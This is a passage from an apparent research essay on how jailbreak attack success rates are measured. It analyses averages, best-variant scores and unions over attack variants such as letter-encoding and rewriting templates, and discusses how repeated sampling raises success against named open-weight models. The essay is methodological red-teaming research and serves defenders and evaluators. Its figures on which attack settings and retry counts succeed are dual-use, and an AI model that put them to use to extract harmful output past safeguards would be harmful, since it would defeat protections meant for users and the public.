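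The number of examples has a less obvious effect. When the encoding changes most or all of the letters, the attack succeeds on 17% to 28% of requests with one example and on none with two or more. This is odd, since the examples are meant to teach the model the code. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that some requests are vulnerable only under particular combinations of settings, but they don't explain why these combinations work. A researcher who fixed the number of examples at four and varied only the encoding would have missed this effect.

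### The case for defenders and researchers

The argument for defenders rests mainly on union coverage. A single ASR covers only one set of settings, but an attacker might try others. A company that protects its deployed model only against the reported variant may leave requests exposed to other variants in the family. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal therefore recommend using union coverage to decide what to fix first.

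For that purpose, a percentage is less useful than a list of which variants succeeded on which requests, but the proposal does not ask for such a list. Maple and his co-authors publish the union for each row and column of their grids but not the results for individual requests, so nobody else can work out the union for another selection of variants, such as the 30 that use a real encoding.

The case for attack researchers relies more on VSM. Suppose one attack has a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, and another has a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. The second has the higher mean ASR, at 40% compared with 16%, even though the first looks stronger when only best ASRs are reported. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal say that the two best ASRs are not on the same scale, because the first is an extreme and the second is close to typical performance.

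They also claim that a new attack with a higher best ASR and the same VSM has improved the extreme case but not the mean. This contradicts their own formula, in which the mean rises in proportion to the best ASR if VSM stays the same. With a VSM of 0.5, for example, raising the best ASR from 50% to 80% raises the mean from 25% to 40%. Contrary to their suggestion, a lower VSM does not always mean progress, because VSM also falls when the best variant gets worse and the others stay the same.

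Unfair comparisons are still a real concern. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack based on a fictional scenario with a rewriting attack on Vicuna-7B, another small open-weight model. The rewriting attack led by 64% to 32% when it ran five separate searches and the fictional scenario got one response per request. When they cut the rewriting attack to one search and allowed the fictional scenario five responses, the fictional scenario led by 66% to 16%. Two papers that each reported one of these comparisons would have contradicted each other, and a reader would have needed the ASR of each variant to see why.

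### Three objections and the replies

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal consider three objections. They take most seriously the objection that best-case ASR is the right number to report because it represents what an attacker can do. They agree that it correctly summarizes the strongest variant and want to keep it. But they reply that the same best-case ASR could come from an attack that works with almost any settings, one that works only after a long search for the right settings, or one whose variants together succeed on far more requests than the best variant does alone.

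The last part of this reply is convincing, but the part about searching is weaker. A high VSM means a long search only for an attacker who doesn't know which variants work, and papers that report a high ASR usually describe the settings that produced it.

Another objection is that readers can already find this information in existing papers, many of which report how ASR changes with one or two settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal answer that such comparisons seldom include the results for individual requests needed to calculate the union. They add that without VSM and union coverage there is no common basis for comparing papers. They are right about the union, but readers can calculate VSM from the ASR of each variant alone, and it offers a common basis only if the papers tested comparable sets of variants.

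The remaining objection is that an attack with many settings has too many variants for anyone to test them all. Maple and his co-authors accept this and ask only that researchers report the results they already have.

Researchers may have tried the rejected variants on only a few requests. The MLCommons benchmark team tried the documented options of each attack on about 15 requests and three models, then kept the settings with the highest ASRs for the main test of 264 requests. Publishing the results of the trial would take very little work, but calculating union coverage over the 264 requests would require running all the rejected variants again.

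The May paper does not discuss the conflict between full reporting and keeping attack settings secret. The MLCommons team keeps the settings for this same benchmark secret so that attackers cannot reuse them and developers cannot train models to resist only the attacks in the test. A full table of ASRs by setting would show attackers which settings to choose. Evaluators could still publish VSM, union coverage and an unlabelled curve without revealing much to attackers, but without the lower panel, outsiders could not discover, for example, that the most successful encoding variants do not encode anything.

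### How far the evidence goes

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal acknowledge that they tested two attack families on small open-weight models with 100 requests. They expect other families to show similar effects but leave testing this to later work. With 100 requests, an ASR of 69% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 78%, so small differences between variants could be due to chance. The largest differences in the grids far exceed this margin of error. It is less certain that the pattern extends to the models people use now, particularly for the encoding attack, where much of the variation may come from models failing to understand the prompt.

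Uptake has been limited so far, even among the proposal's authors. Maple and Kumar both worked on the MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026. The benchmark cites the May paper as evidence that a single ASR may reflect only one configuration, but keeps ASR because it is widely used, easy to interpret and comparable with earlier work. It reports neither VSM nor union coverage.

Other researchers are also dissatisfied with ASR but would add different measures. Xu and colleagues want evaluations to cover stability across runs and transfer between models, since two attacks with similar ASRs may exploit different weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues cite the May proposal for its measures of how sensitive ASR is to settings. They would report these alongside the severity of the output, the resources the attack requires and how much success rises with repeated attempts, and they advise against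 combining all the measures into a single score.

Nobody seems to have applied specification curve analysis to attack variants directly. The nearest use is in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which studies how six models' scores on safety benchmarks change when software around the model divides up a task or reviews the answers. It includes curves with 18 and 384 specifications, which vary the analyst's choices, such as which benchmarks and models to include and how to count answers that the scoring program cannot read.

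## What an average over attack variants measures

To average the ASRs of several variants, an evaluator has to decide how much each of them counts:

mean ASR = sum over v of w(v) × ASR(v), where the weights w(v) add up to 1

A plain average over n variants gives each one a weight of 1/n. In the invented example, variants A, B and C had ASRs of 60%, 40% and 0%, so equal weights gave a mean of 33%. If 80% of attackers use A, 10% use B and 10% use C, the mean is 52%. If nearly all attackers use C, the mean is close to zero. Without knowing the weights, the mean could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

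Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an attack success probability, which depends on the three parts of their probabilistic threat model: the true criterion of success s, the distribution over requests D and the attacker's conditions C. The judge and the request set are imperfect stand-ins for s and D. For a single variant, the ASR estimates the probability that the variant succeeds on a request drawn from D.

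Their formal definition has no distribution over variants, so taking a mean requires specifying one. If W is that distribution, the mean ASR estimates the probability that a variant drawn from W succeeds on a request drawn from D. This is the success rate of someone who picks variants with the probabilities in W.

Two means are hard to compare when they are taken over different or unstated distributions. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares the two-year survival rate under a new treatment with the three-year rate under the old one. On Mistral-7B, the rewriting attack in the May proposal had a mean ASR of 39.7%, and the encoding attack had a mean ASR of 15.9%. The first mean is over templates and rounds and the second is over encodings and examples, so the difference is poor evidence that the rewriting attack usually works better.

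### One grid, several averages

Maple and colleagues published the ASR of every variant in the Mistral-7B grid, so anyone can recalculate the mean with other weights. Each row of this table gives equal weight to the variants it lists and none to the rest.

| Variants included | Number | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 |
| 18 or 26 letters unchanged | 12 | 81% | 40.1% | 0.51 |
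| 26 letters unchanged | 6 | 81% | 65.7% | 0.19 |
| One example shown | 6 | 81% | 31.3% | 0.61 |
| Fewer than 26 letters unchanged | 30 | 28% | 6.0% | 0.79 |

The first four rows have the same best ASR, but the mean ranges from 15.9% to 65.7%. The attack looks very sensitive to its settings with a VSM of 0.80 and fairly consistent with 0.19, although the model, requests and responses are the same in both cases.

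The 15.9% average is the success rate of someone who chooses one of the six encoding settings and one of the six numbers of examples, independently and uniformly at random. Testing six values of each setting is a sensible way to find out how the settings affect success. But it also gives every combination equal weight in the average, and there is no reason to expect those weights to match how often people use each setting.

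An equally weighted average depends on how the tested values are spaced. The grid used 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 examples. An evaluator could instead have tested even steps (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10) or doubled the number each time (1, 2, 4 and 8). In the published results, the mean is 12.9% for the even steps and 17.7% for the doublings.

The encoding setting is a more extreme case. Among codes that replace letters with letters, only one leaves all 26 unchanged, while about 1.5 × 10²⁶ change every letter. A code picked at random leaves one letter unchanged on average, and 99.6% of all codes leave four or fewer. If every code had equal weight, nearly all the weight would fall between the grid's rows for 0 and 5 unchanged letters, which have means of 2.8% and 4.7%, so the overall mean would probably be 3% or 4%. The mean is 15.9% when every tested strength of encoding has equal weight instead. Neither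 weighting has a better claim to be the natural one.

### Which variants belong in the average

The weights would matter less if evaluators first removed the variants that should not be included, using a test like Simonsohn and colleagues' criteria for reasonable specifications. The Mistral-7B grid has candidates for removal at both ends.

The six unencoded variants are at the top. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024), which introduced the attack, defines dispersion as the number of letters that change. Maple and colleagues specify that dispersion is 26 minus their setting, so a setting of 26 means plain text, although their name for the setting, "fixed-size dispersion", could suggest the opposite.

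The results fit this definition. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, gave no harmful answers when the setting was 13 or lower, but answered 33% to 52% of requests harmfully when it was 26. If the scale ran the other way, the model would have refused every plain-text request and complied with up to 52% of fully encoded ones, which is hard to believe of such a small model.

The study has no baseline for plain requests without the examples, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They sent 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B in three forms. The model refused 37% of the plain requests, 60% when the same text was placed unencoded in an attack template, and 91% when the text inside the template was encoded. The 63% of plain requests it didn't refuse is close to the 65.7% mean ASR of the six unencoded variants in Maple and colleagues' grid. The two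 studies used different requests and templates, and a response that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. Still, much of the encoding attack's headline figure may reflect how often Mistral-7B complies with harmful requests without any attack.

Fifteen variants at the bottom of the grid have an ASR of zero, which may be because the model refused or because it could not read the request. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these cases by sending harmless requests in the same form. With one of their encodings, Mistral-7B refused all 100 harmful requests and all 100 harmless ones, and a separate check showed that it could not decode the text. They mark this result as a decoding failure because it doesn't show whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

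A model can also refuse because of the format. On Llama-3.1-8B, putting harmless requests into the attack template without encoding them raised the refusal rate from 10% to 83%. A test that sent only harmful requests would have counted refusals triggered by the template as safe behaviour.

In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) found that models can fail to read a request to varying degrees. She gave ten open-weight models harmful requests in ordinary and altered writing, such as Arabic in Latin letters. On average, the models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic script and 25.4% of those in Latin letters, but off-topic text replaced most of the lost refusals. Only 1.0% of all 12,000 responses contained specific harmful content.

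Yet the models could often decode more than their answers suggested. In Bin Safi's tests, Qwen3-4B picked the correct meaning of a request in Latin letters from four similar options 78.5% of the time, but it refused only 5% of the same requests. Asking models to decode a request before answering it increased refusals in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and script she tested. A low ASR can therefore come from a model that can decode a request but doesn't do so when answering normally.

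For the Mistral-7B grid, nobody has run the reading test that would show which variants to leave out. Simply dropping the fifteen variants that scored zero would be wrong because it would select variants by their results, which a specification curve is meant to prevent. It would also raise the mean to 27.3%. The test would have to apply to every variant, including those that sometimes succeed.

Whether to exclude unreadable variants also depends on what the average is meant to measure. They don't belong if the goal is to measure how well a model refuses harmful requests that it understands, but they should stay in, as failed attacks, if the goal is to measure how often an attack produces harmful output. These are different estimands, and the grid can't be used to decide which one is right.

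### How to move VSM without changing the attack

Because VSM depends on the plain average, an author can raise it by adding variants that don't work. If an evaluator adds m variants that never succeed to a set of n, the mean shrinks by a factor of n / (n + m), and

new VSM = 1 − (1 − old VSM) × n / (n + m)

Adding one more row of six failures to the Mistral-7B grid would lower the mean from 15.9% to 13.7% and raise VSM from 0.80 to 0.83. Adding 36 failures would raise VSM to 0.90. The best ASR and union coverage would stay the same, since a variant that never succeeds can't affect either.

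Leaving out weak variants has the opposite effect. If an author kept only the three-round variants of the rewriting attack on Mistral-7B, the mean would rise from 39.7% to 59.0% and VSM would fall from 0.425 to 0.14. The author could easily justify the smaller set, since the shorter variants added nothing to the union.

This matters because Maple and colleagues want researchers to treat a lower VSM as progress in consistency. Someone proposing a new attack could test it on a narrow range of settings around the best one, and an older attack on a wide range. The new attack would then look more consistent even if the two were equally sensitive. This could happen unintentionally, since people usually know more about which settings suit their own method.

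Preregistering the variants would prevent authors from dropping weak ones after seeing the results, but they would still have to choose the weights. Without the attack success rate of every variant, readers can't tell how much of VSM comes from the choice of grid.

### Averages over ordinary wordings

A mean is the right summary when its weights describe something real, and the clearest example is how often each phrasing occurs in ordinary use. People phrase the same request in many ways, and most of them don't choose a phrasing for its effect on the model's refusals. A developer who wants to know how often a model fails these users needs an average over their phrasings.

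In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define this quantity for ordinary tasks such as mathematics and factual questions. The accessibility of a question is the probability that a model answers it correctly when its wording is drawn from a distribution of reasonable wordings. The mean accessibility over a benchmark is the probability that the model correctly answers a random question in a random wording. They acknowledge that the distribution is generally unknown, and approximate it by giving equal weight to paraphrases that a language model wrote and other models checked. The paraphrases therefore approximate a definite population of wordings.

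Researchers disagree about how much wording matters. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under the conventional scoring method. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Results could vary across attack variants for a similar reason if the judge scores some kinds of response badly.

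Faghih and colleagues found that wording affected correctness beyond random variation. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to two different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on a test of common misconceptions, this happened 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% of the time with the same wording.

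The two findings are compatible because Hua and colleagues mainly compared average accuracy across templates, which can stay stable while some individual answers become correct and others become incorrect. Their human annotators found that the answers to 73% of questions were either all correct or all incorrect across the twelve templates, while correctness varied for the other 27%.

Harmful requests show much the same pattern. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote four other versions of each of 370 requests, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and a hypothetical question, and sent all five versions to five models. Of the 20 comparisons between a new version and the original, only one showed a statistically significant increase in unsafe answers.

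GPT-4o's average unsafe rate over the five versions is 5.8%, compared with 5.4% for the original wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 10.2%, compared with 14.9%. If these versions resemble what people write, the original wording gave a decent estimate of the average unsafe rate for GPT-4o but overestimated it for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That condition is doubtful, and Zhou and colleagues say that their versions are not a sample from any defined population. Three of the four rewordings rely on the same machine-translation tools, so a plain average gives those tools three quarters of the weight. For DeepSeek-V3, this plain average of the unsafe rates is 15.0%, but it drops to 12.2% if the three translated versions together get the same weight as the hypothetical question. According to the judge, the hypothetical version kept the original intent in only 82.4% of cases, so part of its lower unsafe rate comes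 from making milder requests.

Even with the right weights, a mean doesn't show how success is distributed. Faghih and colleagues compared LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B on a test of general knowledge. Their mean accessibility differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points more likely to answer a question correctly in all five wordings and 9.3 points less likely to do so in at least one.

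The difference between a typical wording and the worst one can be much larger for harmful requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful queries, which another language model reworded without using any jailbreak. The share of queries that led to at least one harmful output in 100 samples was 11% with the original wording and 61% with the most harmful rewording of each query. An average over wordings describes the risk from people who don't search for the most harmful one.

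### Weights from real attackers and from a sampling plan

Weights can also come from records of what people try. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, collected 2.2 million conversations from public chatbot datasets and hacking events. A classifier rated the user's text as toxic in 110,229 conversations, and in 36,288 of those it also rated the model's reply as toxic. This gives a success rate of 33%, with each phrasing weighted by how often people used it.

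The number is rough because toxic language is a poor proxy for a dangerous request, many of these users were not trying to jailbreak anything, and the models are now old. The weights are more informative. Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary and predictability. An average meant to represent the general public would therefore put most weight on plain language and very little on elaborate codes or automated rewriting.

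*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) breaks down results by attack family for a red-teaming challenge, an organised attempt to break a model. Participants used impersonation or fictional scenarios in 51% of the dialogues. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for the most successful family, so the average over families must fall between those two figures, whatever the weights. In the Mistral-7B grid, the average could fall anywhere from 0% to 81%, depending almost entirely on the weights.

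Attackers with little skill may copy prompts already in circulation. Their success rate is also an average over variants, but weighting the variants equally estimates it poorly, because papers and forums tend to publicise the settings that work best. If 90% of the people using the encoding attack on Mistral-7B copied the best variant and the rest chose at random from the grid, their mean ASR would be about 74.5%, much nearer to the best variant's 81% than to the plain average of 15.9%. Attackers who learn from their failures would shift the weights further toward the variants that work best.

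An evaluator without data on attackers can still define a meaningful average by declaring a sampling plan, which gives the range of each setting and the probability of each value. The evaluator then draws variants at random following the plan and runs them. The result estimates the expected ASR under the plan, with a calculable margin of error, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Some attacks already apply a random change to the prompt at every attempt, so their average over changes is the success rate of a single attempt.

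A fixed plan is useful for comparing successive versions of a model. If the average falls, the model has become more resistant to that mixture of variants, but the improvement may be uneven. On the Mistral-7B grid, halving the ASR of the six unencoded variants would lower the mean from 15.9% to 10.5%, even if the other 30 variants succeeded as often as before.

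## What the best variant and the union of variants measure

The best ASR and the union need no weights, so they avoid the main difficulty with averages. But both take the highest of several results, and when results depend partly on chance, luck tends to inflate the highest. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that both also generally rise with the number of variants, even if the extra variants are no better than the rest.

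### The best of many noisy results

Suppose an evaluator tests 36 variants, each with a true ASR of 50%, on 100 requests. Each variant's measured ASR has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 36 results will average about 61%, which is about 2.1 standard errors above the true rate, while the mean stays near 50%. VSM, the gap between best and mean as a share of the best, is then about 0.17, even though the variants are equally effective.

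The relative error is larger for weak attacks. If every variant had a true ASR of 10%, the best of 36 would score about 17% on average and VSM would be about 0.40. Maple and colleagues found a similar VSM, 0.425, for the rewriting attack on Mistral-7B, where most of the differences between variants were real. VSM alone therefore can't distinguish real differences between variants from chance.

Picking the best variant overstates its ASR by close to the largest amount when the variants' errors are independent. The variants are normally tested on the same requests, so an easy set raises every ASR together without favouring any one variant. If half the requests always succeeded and the other half always failed, whatever the variant, all 36 variants would score the same and picking the highest score would add no bias.

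Selection noise matters most when several variants have similar scores. In the rewriting attack on Mistral-7B, the best variant scored 69% and the next best 55%, so luck probably didn't decide the winner. This is less clear for the encoding attack on Qwen3-0.6B, where the best ASR of 52% comes from one of the six unencoded variants and the other five scored between 33% and 39%. If all six had a true ASR of 39.5%, which is their average, the best of them would still average about 46% and would reach 52% about one time in 25. The winner is probably better than the others, but 52% likely overestimates its ASR on new requests.

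The remedy is to choose the variant on one set of requests and score it on another. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the best variant's success on the requests used to find it and its success on new requests as different estimands. An evaluator with 100 requests can pick the best variant on 50, score it on the other 50, then swap the halves and average the two scores. This takes no further calls to the model if the evaluator has kept the result for every variant and request. With the 36 identical variants, the score would average the correct 50%.

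Choosing on fewer requests makes picking the wrong variant more likely, so the new score will on average be a little below the ASR of the truly best variant. The MLCommons team accepted a good deal of this risk by choosing settings on about 15 requests before its main test. With 36 equally good variants and a true ASR of 50%, the highest-scoring variant in a trial that small would score about 77% on average. Publishing that score would be very misleading, but the main test replaces it with a fair one as long as the main set excludes the trial requests.

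Rerunning the best variant on the same requests removes the luck in the model's responses, but not the luck of a variant that happens to suit those particular requests. If a variant got harmful answers to 61 of 100 requests, that is still an accurate record of what happened, but it would be a mistake to expect 61% next time.

### One try against many

The best ASR gives each request one run of one variant, while the union gives it as many runs as there are variants. That would help even if all the variants were identical, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

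1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, this is 30% for 36 tries and 98% for 392.

The second number comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Their own attack varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It generated 392 responses, eight for each of 49 settings, and a scoring model selected the most promising one for the judge. The rival attack optimized a string of text over 500 steps but got only one response, to the final prompt. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their attack and 31% for the rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have generated one response to each of 392 of the 500 prompts that the rival attack produced along the way.

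They also checked whether the word-choice settings mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. With one response per request, the ASR was about 20% under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, where the choice of words is most random. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally, while others succeeded less often, so the average hardly changed.

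Models with the same ASR of 20% can have very different results after many tries. A model that always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest still has an ASR of 20% after 49 tries, while one that complies with every request a fifth of the time reaches almost 100%.

Sending plain requests repeatedly, with no attack, can succeed more often than most attacks. A large comparison by Junjie Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 attacks about 50 tries per request but sent the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison, the plain requests had an ASR of 31%, the best attack reached 88%, and most of the other attacks scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to this model 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once.

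The two studies used different judges, which may account for some of the remaining gap of five percentage points. Some of the requests were also mild. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities and found that complying with only one would clearly break the usage policy. Still, much of the best attack's apparent advantage could have come from the extra tries. Chouldechova and colleagues want any study that counts success within K tries to show that its attack beats K repetitions of the plain request.

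In *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Beyer, Scholten and colleagues measured the effect of repetition for four attacks on four models. For the rewriting attack that Maple and colleagues used, the ASR on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 12% with one response per request to 36% with 50. Extra tries can also reverse a ranking. Under an attack that uses the model's weights to optimize a string of text, Google's Gemma 3 1B had a lower ASR than Llama 3.1 8B with one response (25% against 32%) but a higher one with 50 (73% against 65%). Beyer and colleagues also list the number of tries behind the published success rates of 13 methods, which ranges from 1 to 10,000.

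Mistakes by the judge add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, a request that never truly succeeds still has a 30% chance of entering the union of 36 variants. This seems not to have been a serious problem in the encoding grid for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge recorded no successes in the 2,400 responses to the 24 most heavily encoded variants, so it rarely made this mistake with responses of that kind.

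### Whether the variants complement each other

Maple and colleagues take a union well above the best ASR as a sign that the variants are complementary, meaning that they succeed on different requests. They draw this conclusion about the three templates of the rewriting attack. To separate the effect of the templates from that of repeated sampling, they ran only one search per template, although the attack allows several in parallel. But the union still covers three searches per request, so it includes the extra tries that the design was meant to exclude.

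If the templates succeeded independently of one another, the union for templates with ASRs of a, b and c would be 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). The table compares this value with the reported unions and with a limit on what the best template could achieve in three runs.

| Model and rounds | Best template, one run | Three templates, reported | Three templates, if independent | Best template, three runs, at most |
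|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 1 round | 24% | 48% | 48.9% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 rounds | 47% | 75% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 rounds | 69% | 88% | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 35% | 66% | 67.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2 rounds | 61% | 88% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 rounds | 75% | 93% | 96.5% | 98.4% |

The reported unions are all slightly smaller than they would be if the templates succeeded independently, probably because some requests are hard for every template. If the templates specialized in different requests, their successes would overlap less than chance predicts and the unions would be larger. With 100 requests, though, any one of these shortfalls could be due to chance.

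The last column assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed, which is the most favourable case for repetition. Requests that nearly always fail would bring the result closer to the single-run ASR. After three rounds on Mistral-7B, we would therefore expect three runs of the authority template to succeed on between 69% and 97% of requests. The reported union of 88% falls within that range, so it could be better or worse than repeating the one template.

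The independence check also can't show whether using different templates adds anything over repeating one. Suppose three templates each have an ASR of 50%. In one case, each template always succeeds on its own fixed half of the requests, and the halves overlap only by chance. In the other, each template has a 50% chance of succeeding on any request each time it is run. The union is 87.5% in both cases. But running one template three times would give 50% in the first case and 87.5% in the second, so the other templates add something only in the first.

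Maple and colleagues therefore needed a control that runs one template three times, with fresh responses each time. They report no such test, so the claim that the templates are complementary is unproven. The test would require only two more runs of a template they had already used.

Their encoding grids give a hint that some variants complement each other. On Llama-3.1-8B, the six unencoded variants together reached 31 requests. They would have reached about 49 if they had succeeded independently, so changing the number of examples mostly reached the same requests again. The six variants with 18 letters unchanged reached 16 requests, compared with about 30 under independence. The two groups shared four requests, close to the five expected by chance. On Qwen3-0.6B, the two groups reached 83 and 12 requests and shared ten, as chance predicts. Changing the encoding therefore seems to have reached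 different requests more often than changing the number of examples did. The counts are small, and confirming the pattern would require the same control.

Three rounds also give the attacker three tries, so some of the gain over one round could come from repetition alone. On Mistral-7B, the authority template succeeded on 24% of requests after one round. Three independent repetitions of that round would reach at most 56%, but three rounds of rewriting reached 69%. The other two templates also exceeded this limit on Mistral-7B, which suggests that the later rounds did more than repeat the first. On Qwen3-0.6B, only the authority template exceeded the limit, by less than three percentage points.

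Beyer and colleagues tested this more directly by sampling 50 responses to the prompt from each step of an attack and comparing the steps. Only one of the four attacks, the one that optimizes a string of text, consistently produced better prompts as it went on. They suspected that much of the success of attacks such as the rewriting attack comes from getting another response at every step. They did not test Mistral-7B, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but the results are a good reason to include repetition as a control for every setting that adds tries.

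### What a union can establish

If the judge made no errors, the model gave a harmful response to every request in the union at least once, whether because of an effective variant or by chance. The union is therefore a lower bound on the set of requests that an attacker could get through with unlimited tries.

More variants or more tries can only add requests to the union. No encoding variant reached 57 of the requests on Llama-3.1-8B in those 36 tries, but a defender can't treat these requests as safe, because more tries could reach them.

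A union is much less useful for comparing attacks. On Mistral-7B the encoding attack has a union of 100% and the rewriting attack one of 88%, but the encoding attack had 36 variants and the rewriting attack only nine. To compare them, an evaluator has to give both the same number of tries or plot success against the attacker's budget.

### The worst case for each image

Image-classifier researchers had to choose between measuring the best attack and measuring the union before jailbreak research began. Their attacks make small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Papers on defences often listed the error rate under each attack and compared defences by the highest rate, which corresponds to the best ASR. Goodfellow (2018) proposed attack bundling instead in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for such tests. The evaluator runs every attack on every image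 and counts an error for each image on which at least one attack fools the classifier.

Goodfellow showed that the bundled error rate can be far higher than the error rate of any single attack. Suppose there are n images and n attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on exactly one image, different from the others. The highest error rate for a single attack is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, while the bundled error rate is 100%. He also noted that n random restarts of a single attack count as n bundled attacks. A high bundled error rate is therefore not by itself evidence that the attacks differ in kind.

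Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, likewise recommended reporting the worst result for each image. They noted that this also makes it possible to rank two defences when each looks better against a different attack. But they added that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the worst case for each image, and that running many nearly identical attacks is not useful.

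In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) turned the idea into a fixed test called AutoAttack. It runs four different kinds of attack with the same settings on every classifier, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. They tested 49 classifiers that always give the same answer for the same image. For all but one, the share of images still labelled correctly under attack was lower than the classifier's makers had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points lower for eight.

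These drops came mostly from using a better attack, and very little from combining attacks. For each of the 49 classifiers, the four attacks together lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points more than the strongest of them alone. Combining attacks mainly protected against relying on the wrong one. For example, one classifier had an accuracy of 89% under the first attack and 0% under the second.

In the jailbreak grids of Maple and colleagues, the union's ASR exceeds the best variant's by 18 to 33 points. Randomness probably accounts for part of the contrast with AutoAttack. Each attack in AutoAttack searches for at least 100 steps against a deterministic classifier, so chance can add little to the union. It can add much more when each jailbreak variant gets only one random response from a language model.

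Croce and Hein changed their rule for classifiers that have a random component. They ran the test five times and, for each image, used the attack that did better on average over the five runs, so a single lucky success was not enough. Language models resemble these classifiers more than the other 49. The same rule applied to jailbreaks would estimate

average over r of the maximum over v of p(v, r)

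where p(v, r) is the probability that variant v succeeds on request r in one run. This is the success rate of someone who knows the best variant for each request but can use it only once. It is at least as high as the true best ASR and no higher than the expected union. Running one template three times can't raise it, so a value well above the best ASR would be evidence that the variants are complementary.

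Estimating it takes several responses for every combination of variant and request. With only a few, selection noise would be severe, because the evaluator is now choosing a separate winner for every request. As before, the evaluator can correct for this by choosing the winners on some of the responses and scoring them on the rest.

AutoAttack became a common standard for testing defences on images. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the RobustBench leaderboard, which had results for more than 120 defences. The leaderboard listed each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate, because a later attack might lower the figure further.

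Jailbreak research has kept the rule that one success is enough, but it has no shared set of attacks or common limit on effort. Image researchers can limit how much an attacker may change an image. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a software toolbox for jailbreak tests, points out that text has no natural equivalent. The toolbox instead records the number of model calls, the time and the computation for each attack. It separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling responses to it, because some attacks use nearly all their effort on finding prompts and others on sampling. It also scores the prompt at every step of an attack, so a researcher can see whether later prompts are better or there are just more of them.

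Terminology is still inconsistent. Chouldechova and colleagues found two papers that define "Top-1" ASR differently. In one, a request counts as a success if any of the attack's attempts on it succeeds, as in a union. In the other, Top-1 is the ASR of the single best variant.

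## Why an attacker's choice of variant differs from an analyst's choice of specification

An average over specifications estimates a real quantity only if they share an estimand, none is preferable, the researcher fixes the set without regard to the results, and anyone who picked just one would do so out of bias. Attack variants fail all four conditions when the person choosing the variant wants the attack to work:

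1. Two variants are two different attacks, so their success rates don't estimate a common quantity.
2. The attacker has reasons to prefer some variants to others.
3. The attacker can choose after seeing results, and can invent variants that the evaluator never tested.
4. A variant chosen because it succeeds really does produce more harmful output, so the attacker's preference is part of the threat.

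If these premises are right, the average over the tested variants doesn't estimate the success rate of an attacker who chooses among them, and it will usually be lower than that rate. Each premise is open to a serious objection, and some of these limit the conclusion.

### Two variants are two attacks

The hurricane specifications all estimate roughly the same quantity, so if feminine names add 1.63 deaths to an average storm, a specification that gives 12 is wrong. Each variant in the encoding grid for Mistral-7B gives the model a different prompt, so the variants can have different success rates that are all correct. One variant succeeded on 81 of 100 requests and the other fifteen succeeded on none. Testing them on a million requests would make each rate more precise but wouldn't bring the rates closer together.

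Exams give good reason to doubt that this matters. Teachers average the marks on an arithmetic exam to measure a student's ability, even though the questions differ in content and difficulty. Each variant could likewise be one question in a test, and the average would estimate how robust the model is in general.

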